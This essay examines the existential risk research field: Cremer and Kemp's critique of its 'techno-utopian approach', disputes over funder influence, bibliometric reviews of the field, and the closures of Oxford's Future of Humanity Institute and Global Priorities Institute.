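Less than a year earlier, Carla Zoe Cremer had warned about relying on so few donors. After the collapse she wrote *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), in which she argued that effective altruists spread their ideas efficiently by passing them between institutions, across barriers that normally restrain favouritism, and that fairness and intellectual rigour suffered as a result. An online post, *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, expressed surprise at how little effective altruists had publicly discussed her proposed reforms since the collapse. It described some, such as whistleblower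 protection, as obviously worth adopting and others, such as democratic control of funding, as more complicated.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when she and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, wrote *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a single framework dominated existential risk studies, and called it the techno-utopian approach. It combines three positions:

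- Transhumanism, including its interest in much longer lives and minds that run on computers.
- Total utilitarianism, which holds that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, no matter who has it or when. Adding a billion happy people makes the world better on this view, even if nobody already alive benefits.
- Strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effects on the far future, even over helping people now.

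The three positions support each other. If a technologically advanced civilisation could contain an enormous number of very happy beings, permanently losing that future would be an enormous loss, and preventing that loss would take priority over almost everything else. Bostrom calculated that there could be 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. If that many are at stake, an action that reduces the chance of losing them by only 1 in 10⁴⁸ saves an expected 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the decision would depend on a researcher's guess.

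Cremer and Kemp's clearest objection was to the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which he tied to reaching "technological maturity". A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. The extinction of *Homo sapiens* might not count as one if posthumans replaced the species. Most people who hear the phrase "existential risk" would not expect either result.

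Cremer and Kemp also argued that few people hold these views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. They accepted that an unpopular view can be true, but thought it dangerous for one unusual view to guide research that affects everyone.

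They also wrote that the field relied on arbitrary categories of risk and ignored methods that disaster researchers already used. They questioned "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, and asked why this would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They worried about how governments might use the research, since an official who believes that extinction is near may find it easy to justify emergency powers, and those powers could themselves cause a catastrophe.

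### Is it really dominant?

Cremer and Kemp supported their claim of dominance with citation counts. In May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had a combined 1,046 citations in Google Scholar, while a 2018 paper that proposed looking at vulnerability and exposure had 24. But Bostrom's papers were much older, and dividing by the years since publication gives an average of about 39 citations a year for each of his papers and 8 for the newer one. A gap of about fivefold is still large, but many people cite a paper to define a term without sharing its author's hopes for posthumanity.

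The techno-utopian approach is also hard to define precisely. Cremer and Kemp call it an "ideal type", like capitalism, which no real example has to match exactly. This is a normal way to describe a school of thought, but it means that a longtermist who rejects transhumanism can still count as an example, so a critic who wants to show that the field is diverse will struggle to find a counterexample.

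Their description fits Bostrom's early papers very well, but it fits some later work less well. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on utilitarianism, such as duties to other generations and the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp reply that these are reasons to care about extinction but do not support strong longtermism. This is a good reply, but a researcher who wants to prevent extinction does not need to accept strong longtermism.

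### Their reforms

They proposed separating three kinds of inquiry that Bostrom's definition combines. The first is the study of how catastrophes happen. The second, which they called extinction ethics, asks what would be good or bad about human extinction. The third, existential ethics, asks the same about different forms of society. They also wanted the field to use more modern methods of risk assessment, include a wider range of people and approaches, and let the public deliberate on its policy recommendations.

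The separation would work well for much of the research itself. An agronomist can estimate how many people would starve in a nuclear winter without deciding how much unborn posthumans matter. It would work less well for choosing what to research. A funder with a million dollars to spend on either nuclear winter or AI has to decide which outcomes are worse, and that requires a value judgment. Making such judgments explicit would still be an improvement.

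Democratic control is harder to defend as a way of finding neglected risks. The US government, which answers to voters, largely stopped funding nuclear winter research for decades. A public vote in 2009 would probably not have given much money to AI safety either. Citizens' panels seem better suited to judging policies, such as whether to cool the planet artificially, because the results affect everyone.

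Cremer's own list of reforms for effective altruism went further than the paper. She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, depend less on technology billionaires, publish how it makes funding decisions, pay for critical work and give members some control over grants. One commenter pointed out that it was not clear who would break up a private foundation, since its donors can legally give their money to whomever they like.

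### What Cremer said happened before publication

Alongside the paper, Cremer published her account, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, on an effective altruist forum. The published text was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of those reviewers because they expected scepticism from them.

Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. Some people told them that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or did not dominate the field, and then tried to prevent publication. Cremer said these people were often senior scholars, and acted largely out of fear that the paper would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked her in private but did not want to be named. She said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

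She also wrote, without giving figures, that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Committed effective altruists may have been defending their movement, or they may have known the arguments better and so noticed more faults, as specialists seem to have done in the medical grant competition.

Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to consider paying for in-depth criticism. One grant-maker wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another commenter said whoever had warned the authors about offending funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, also wanted to fund critiques.

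### What readers disputed

Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. The most detailed critic complained that it covered too many subjects and often asserted that a problem existed, with only a citation or two as support. The critic also asked why the paper did not answer the usual case for differential technological development, or explain how a democracy would represent future generations, who can't vote.

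The reply on behalf of the authors was that they had meant to list unanswered questions, not to settle them, and that nobody asked the field's best-known papers to answer every objection. The complaint about a double standard had some merit. But the paper also calls the techno-utopian approach "methodologically flawed" and too risky to rely on, and readers could reasonably expect more argument for that verdict.

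Commenters then debated whether funders should pay for criticism they consider bad. One thought funders had a responsibility not to spread arguments that were both wrong and harmful. Others found this alarming, because a funder who believes in the framework will naturally find attacks on it unconvincing. A referee judging an attack on his own discipline faces the same difficulty, but he usually judges alongside others and does not own the money.

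### Which of the claims can be checked

Nobody succeeded in stopping publication. The paper came out in 2021 and again in 2024 in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by two researchers from Kemp's centre. In highlights added to the 2024 version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) wrote more bluntly that the approach is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

Retaliation is harder to check, but there is some evidence against a general ban on the authors. Open Philanthropy supported the research for *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kemp co-wrote. It cites the 2021 paper on the field's lack of diversity and suggests more research on subjects other than AI. This does not show that all critics were safe. The lead author worked for another organisation, which may have received the money, and Kemp was by then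 well known. A doctoral student with the same opinions might have fared worse without anyone hearing about it.

Readers can't check Cremer's account of the private conversations, because she didn't name the people who advised against publishing or the people who agreed with her in secret. She had good reasons to protect them.

Fear that a funder will punish criticism can do harm even if it is unfounded, because it can still keep researchers quiet. Public reassurances help only a little, since they are easy for a funder to give and an applicant whose next proposal fails usually can't tell why. On the third check, the funders' stated reasons count in their favour, but their notes on applications from known critics would be more useful evidence.

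### Student groups and fellowships

Donors also influence which students enter the field. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Open Philanthropy and other donors close to effective altruism were paying for clubs, courses and fellowships on AI risk at leading universities such as Stanford. Student organisers could receive up to 80,000 dollars a year. That October, *Politico* described a fellowship programme, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed people working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to remote dangers.

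Open Philanthropy's spokesman told the *Post* that harms such as algorithmic racism also deserved a strong response, but that both they and the larger danger came from systems that do not behave as their makers intend. He said the foundation had chosen to work on the larger danger because others were neglecting it as speculative. It had worked on pandemics for similar reasons before COVID-19.

At a university with no course on human extinction, a funded student club may be the only place where a student hears about the subject, and whoever picks the reading list decides which risk comes first. Geologists and economists also pay students to take up their subjects, but a geology student has lecturers, textbooks and rival departments to compare. Some club members would have become interested in AI anyway, so counting those who go on to work in AI safety would exaggerate the club's effect.

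### What the field studies

Researchers tried to measure the field in two reviews published in 2025. For one of them, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, in July 2024 for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cited many of the same works, dropped groups that had little to do with the subject (some were about the "existential risk" of an illness to a patient), and kept ten groups containing 1,105 documents.

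Sundaram and Mani used simpler searches for their review. Besides the Scopus counts, they found 244 documents for "existential risk" and 76 for "global catastrophic risk" in the Web of Science database. OpenAlex gave far more results, partly because it also searches full text where available and so finds passing mentions. The two reviews are not entirely independent, because Lalitha Sundaram worked on both, and she, Kemp and Mani all had posts at the Cambridge centre.

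Jehn and colleagues agree with Sundaram and Mani that the field grew quickly after 2010. In the OpenAlex data, output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Both studies also found that most of the work comes from the United States and Britain, about 60% according to Jehn and colleagues and 64.8% according to Sundaram and Mani. In Sundaram and Mani's search, South America contributed 3.4% and Africa 1.1%. They say that Asia and Africa have no institution explicitly devoted to these risks, but their appendix lists one at Kyoto University and one at Peking University among the institutions mainly dedicated to them.

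About 75% of the authors in the OpenAlex data were men, judging by first names, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. Most of those ten worked at a few organisations, including the Oxford and Cambridge centres.

AI was the largest topic, with around a quarter of the documents in a typical year, and climate change was a close second. Nuclear war did not form its own cluster, and few documents covered asteroids or ecosystem collapse. Many scientists who study those risks never use the field's terms, so these figures, like the earlier Scopus counts, understate how much research there is on them.

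### Do the topics follow the money?

The topics of publications on existential risk only partly matched Open Philanthropy's grants. AI came first in both, but it received 59% of the money in the 2021 totals and accounted for only about a quarter of the publications. Climate change was the second-largest topic in the literature, although it had no category of its own in those totals. Climate researchers have plenty of public money, and some of them have started to use the term "existential risk".

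The timing also counts against the simple claim that donors moved the field towards AI. Open Philanthropy began spending heavily on AI after 2015, so if its money had redirected these researchers, AI's share of the documents should have risen afterwards. Jehn and colleagues found that the proportions of the main topics had stayed fairly similar since about 2010, apart from a few changes such as a long decline in work on governance and a burst of papers on pandemics in 2020. They say that attention to AI has intensified, but this could refer to the number of papers on AI more than their share of the total.

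This is a weak test because their search misses most of the work the donors funded. A technical paper on how a machine exploits flaws in its reward may not mention existential risk, and academic catalogues often omit company reports and forum posts. The money could have changed what AI safety researchers do with little effect on these data.

Researchers also influenced donors. Jehn and colleagues attribute the emphasis on AI to the interests of the field's early scholars, who were writing about it before the large grants arrived. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and wrote in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI. Musk recommended Bostrom's book before he promised money for AI safety. These donors seem to have funded AI research because researchers had persuaded them, and their grants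 then paid for more researchers who agreed. Rapid progress in AI could also have influenced both groups. A correlation between grants and topics would look much the same whether donors influenced researchers, researchers influenced donors, or progress in AI influenced both.

FTX's collapse offers a way to test whether donors' money determined which risks researchers studied, because it took funding away for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. One could compare people whose FTX grants were never paid with people who had similar grants from another donor, and see who changed topic over the following years. If most of those who lost the money carried on with the same subject, donors had mainly been supporting interests that researchers already had. If they moved to whatever the remaining donors preferred, funding had determined which risks they studied.

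## The closure of two Oxford institutes, 2017 to 2026

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £13.3 million, which Sandberg says was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford closed the institute about six years later, with a large part of the money unspent. A second Oxford institute concerned with the long-term future closed in 2025. Most of the evidence about what went wrong at FHI comes from its former staff, because Oxford has said almost nothing about it.

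### Forty people on short contracts

FHI had received £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy the year before. The 2018 grant alone was about ten times what the Martin School had given the institute in its first seven years. FHI could spend it on whatever it thought most important, so it no longer had to study insurance companies' computer models to pay its staff.

Researchers set up their own teams within FHI, including one on biological risks. A Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, paid promising young people to spend two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme supported doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. At its peak FHI had around 40 staff, most of them not philosophers, plus interns and visitors. Ough writes that it had outgrown the body that housed it. Oxford has well over forty philosophers, so this is probably true only if they are counted narrowly,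 but FHI was certainly very large for an institute housed within another body.

The Future of Humanity Institute hired people on contracts of two or three years, because dismissing a university employee is very difficult and Bostrom wanted to take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates that about 30% of them got an extension. This policy suited the research but created a lot of paperwork. With 40 staff on contracts averaging two and a half years, 16 contracts would run out every year, each requiring a renewal or a new hire.

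Short contracts also left FHI unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze. An institute like FHI could lose most of its people in three years without recruiting, while a department of permanent lecturers would lose only those who retired or resigned.

### How a faculty could stop an institute with plenty of money

An Oxford institute is part of the university and can't employ people or accept grants in its own name, so FHI needed the faculty's administrators to advertise a post, issue a contract or spend a donation.

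An FHI administrator invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account at the faculty, after both the donor and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about 15 hours, or two days of work, which is tolerable for a million pounds but absurd for a few thousand. But somebody in the faculty presumably had to deal with many of the same emails, so the number is as good evidence that the faculty's administrators were overworked as that they were obstructive.

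Some delays had more serious consequences. In 2020, Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave arrived. A donor offered the money, but the project needed outside software engineers, and accepting the grant was too complicated for the university, so the expansion never happened.

The faculty and FHI also judged work by different standards. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The British government uses assessments of published research to divide money among universities, which gives faculties a practical reason to want such papers. Faculties also have to teach, while FHI's researchers did not have to.

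In its early years FHI wrote many conventional papers, partly because its grants required them. Large private gifts removed much of that pressure, so FHI became less useful to the faculty while also becoming more work for it. Even with donors' money, FHI still depended on the university as its employer.

Bostrom thought the faculty's approach to hiring came from centuries of teaching the same subjects. He said that when a specialist in ancient philosophy retires after 40 years, the faculty hires another. He meant this as a criticism, but students need someone to teach them Aristotle every year, and a faculty that replaced its specialists with whoever had the most exciting ideas would struggle to provide such a teacher.

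FHI irritated the faculty in smaller ways too. Its staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator before he helped to start the Cambridge centre, later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways.

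### The freeze of 2020 and the departures that followed

Several FHI staff told Ough (2025) that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* also describes a shared document from 2019 in which FHI staff listed threats to the institute's survival and voted on them. Many suggested some version of a conflict with administrators, and the list included a hiring freeze.

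The freeze came in 2020 and covered fundraising as well as hiring. According to Sandberg and the closure statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) website, the faculty imposed it, but according to Ough, the university did. The difference matters because the faculty's philosophers might have acted on a low opinion of FHI's research, while the university's central administrators would more likely have worried about money, law or management.

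Many universities restricted hiring that year because of the pandemic, so a freeze was not suspicious in itself. But a former FHI employee says the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. If so, the pandemic can't fully explain FHI's freeze.

FHI's largest team left in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Allan Dafoe had started the team in 2017 to study how governments and companies should manage AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

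FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to Oxford's vice-chancellor for giving the institute more autonomy. According to FHI staff, Oxford reacted badly. A university has reason to be wary when a donor asks it to change how it governs one of its institutes, even if the request is sensible.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly, did not communicate enough with his staff, and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it had set FHI back "administratively by about a year".

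That year FHI moved to an office on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Oxford occasionally allowed an appointment after negotiations, but by June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. The collapse of FTX later that year ended hopes of a large new source of funding.

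### The 1996 email and the decision to close

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres was about to publish an email that Bostrom had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it, he gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example of a blunt sentence that he liked and believed to be true. He also used a racial slur to show how he thought other people would hear the sentence.

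Bostrom published the email himself, along with an apology in which he called it disgusting and completely repudiated it. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in people's abilities, and said it was outside his expertise to judge whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Critics thought he should have rejected a genetic explanation outright. A former member of FHI called the apology insensitive, and Torres cited the affair as evidence that longtermism is linked to eugenics.

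Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated him. For about seven months he was not allowed to contact his colleagues or do anything for FHI, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with his staff because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

Senior staff had looked for ways to save FHI. They considered letting a chief executive run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered moving it to one of Oxford's colleges or the Faculty of Physics, or taking it out of the university, but many of them valued the connection with Oxford and did not want to leave. None of these plans succeeded.

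In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, heard about FHI's coming closure from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that handing in his laptop had removed "a part of my extended mind".

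### Why did Oxford close it?

Oxford said publicly that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised FHI's "important contribution" to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

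A shortage of administrators is believable. Sandberg, who has no reason to make excuses for the faculty, also cites its limited capacity for hiring to explain why so much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The same shortage could explain the ban on fundraising, because every new grant creates more work. But a university can choose to hire more administrators, and FHI had money. A shortage also doesn't explain why FHI couldn't move to the Faculty of Physics, since that would have relieved the philosophers of the work. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move, but they have published no proof, and the physicists may simply have heard about the 308 emails.

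Most of those who blame hostility worked for FHI. Bostrom told Ough that new rules and procedures had seemed designed "to throw sand into the gears". Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that he also complained of a "pressure to conform". Sandberg called the process a gradual suffocation. An academic from another department, with less obvious reason to take sides, told Ough that Oxford's philosophers did not seem to have much regard for FHI. This makes hostility plausible, but a low opinion of FHI does not show that the philosophers tried to close it.

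If the philosophers were hostile, they were probably more hostile to FHI than to its subject. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, published papers on human extinction. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough remarks that the lab sounded much like FHI, but with an entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy.

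FHI's supporters also admit that it made mistakes. Sandberg concedes in his final report that it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged several messages to other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Cotton-Barratt had made similar complaints three years earlier. Both men admired the institute and had nothing to gain by faulting it, so their criticism is better evidence than the accusations that FHI and its critics made against each other. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, was harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but a bad one in the head of an institute that depended on politics.

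The email can't have caused the original conflict, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, an unnamed commenter claims to have been consulted for an earlier review of FHI's place in Oxford, and describes its relations with the university at the time as "already highly dysfunctional". But the affair may have hastened FHI's closure. It left FHI without its only negotiator for most of 2023, and within a few months of his return the faculty decided not to renew the contracts. It would also have made FHI harder to defend within Oxford.

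In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one contributor compared Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes for colourful fish, and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole. Another had heard gossip that the trouble came largely from FHI's expansion, because the university disliked its hiring so many junior people. Someone else objected that this was only a small part of the story.

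The explanation that best fits the order of events is that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) expanded quickly after 2017 and neglected the people whose help it needed. Administrators who were already short of time had little reason to make exceptions for it. By 2021 FHI was asking its largest donor to intervene, and the institute and the university had good reason to distrust each other. How much hostility contributed is uncertain, and the minutes of a few faculty meetings could change the answer.

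None of the reasons on record for closing FHI was that its research was bad, though people disagreed about its quality. Cremer told Ough that a good part of it was poor and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risks, while Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on catastrophic risk, said FHI backed up its fame with serious research. One commenter on the effective altruist forum sympathised with Oxford because they thought FHI had blurred the line between science and activism, for example by proposing a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial. The philosophers may have agreed with the critics, but Oxford praised FHI's contribution when it closed the institute, so the closure is very weak evidence against the case for worrying about human extinction.

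### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a useful comparison because it belonged to the same faculty and shared many of FHI's interests, but behaved much more like an ordinary academic institute. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director, and MacAskill's *Nonprofits* lists him as a co-founder. GPI studied how people who want to do the most good should choose between causes, and tried to interest other academics in the question.

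According to its archived website, the Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018, held 20 academic workshops, and trained young economists who went on to places such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Its philosophers published in leading journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. It later appointed an economist, Vivalt, as director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she wrote that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job, so she had a conventional academic post to return to.

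Some of GPI's papers criticized the usual arguments for reducing existential risk. In one of them, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023, David Thorstad argued that people who think the risk is very high have less reason than they suppose to make reducing it an overwhelming priority.

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. With a 10% risk per century, the average would rise from nine to ten. Either way, making this century completely safe gains only one extra century on average. That would still be a great achievement, but the astronomical numbers that longtermists often cite also depend on the risk falling sharply later and staying low. Longtermists often assume that it will, and Thorstad's point was that this assumption needs a separate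 argument.

A referee could check this without an opinion on posthumans or superintelligence. In his 2025 book, Ough called GPI "less zany" than FHI and more academically legible, and pointed out that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July that year.

GPI's website gives no reason for the closure, and Oxford does not appear to have published one. Lack of money is possible, but GPI had several funders, and after a grant in February 2023 Open Philanthropy had recommended two more, together worth about £2.4 million. Some of GPI's people may have wanted to work on AI instead, as MacAskill now does, or the faculty may have tired of GPI too.

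If GPI did keep recruiting while FHI could not, conventional work and better relations probably helped it for several years, but they did not keep it open permanently. We don't know who decided to close GPI, so we can't count it as a second case of Oxford pushing out existential risk researchers, even though the two closures were close together.

Universities also close interdisciplinary institutes that don't study human extinction. In February 2026 University College London announced that at the end of July it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, which worked mainly on the arts and humanities. According to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026), the college said the institute was not financially sustainable. An institute that belongs to no single discipline is often easier to cut than a department with its own students. FHI's case was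 more unusual because it had money it could not spend.

### Cambridge, and where the Oxford researchers went

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk stayed open after FHI closed, and its researchers helped write both 2025 reviews of the field. It had eminent founders and a more suitable host than FHI did. For years it was part of an interdisciplinary research centre, and in 2023 Cambridge grouped it with two AI centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. An ecologist or a lawyer could work there without satisfying a committee of philosophers. The interdisciplinary setting probably helped the centre survive, although University College London's institute was interdisciplinary too.

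Newer university research tends to focus on AI, which is easier to explain to a dean than research on humanity's future as a whole. Besides the lab in the philosophy faculty, Oxford has AI governance researchers at the Martin School, where Toby Ord worked for a time after FHI closed.

Many of the best-known people from the two Oxford institutes no longer work for a university, though some of them left before the closures. The table is based mainly on Ough's book.

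| Person or team | Later workplace |
|---|---|
| FHI's AI governance team | Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent non-profit since 2021 |
| Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse (FHI), William MacAskill (GPI) | Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI |
| Anders Sandberg (FHI) | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, an independent institute in Stockholm |
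| Stuart Armstrong (FHI) | A start-up company working on AI safety |
| Jan Leike (FHI) | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Nick Bostrom (FHI) | Macrostrategy Research Initiative |

Most of the researchers carried on with similar work after these moves, so the closures seem to have done less damage than they might have. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, before the freeze. If he had, its staff could have spent those years on research rather than emails, but they would have lost the Oxford name while they were still using it to persuade governments to listen.

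GPI's work is harder to replace. Forethought concentrates on AI, and a company that builds AI has little reason to pay a philosopher to study whether preventing extinction matters more than preventing malaria. Independent organisations can hire without a faculty's approval, but they can't award doctorates and must keep their donors interested.
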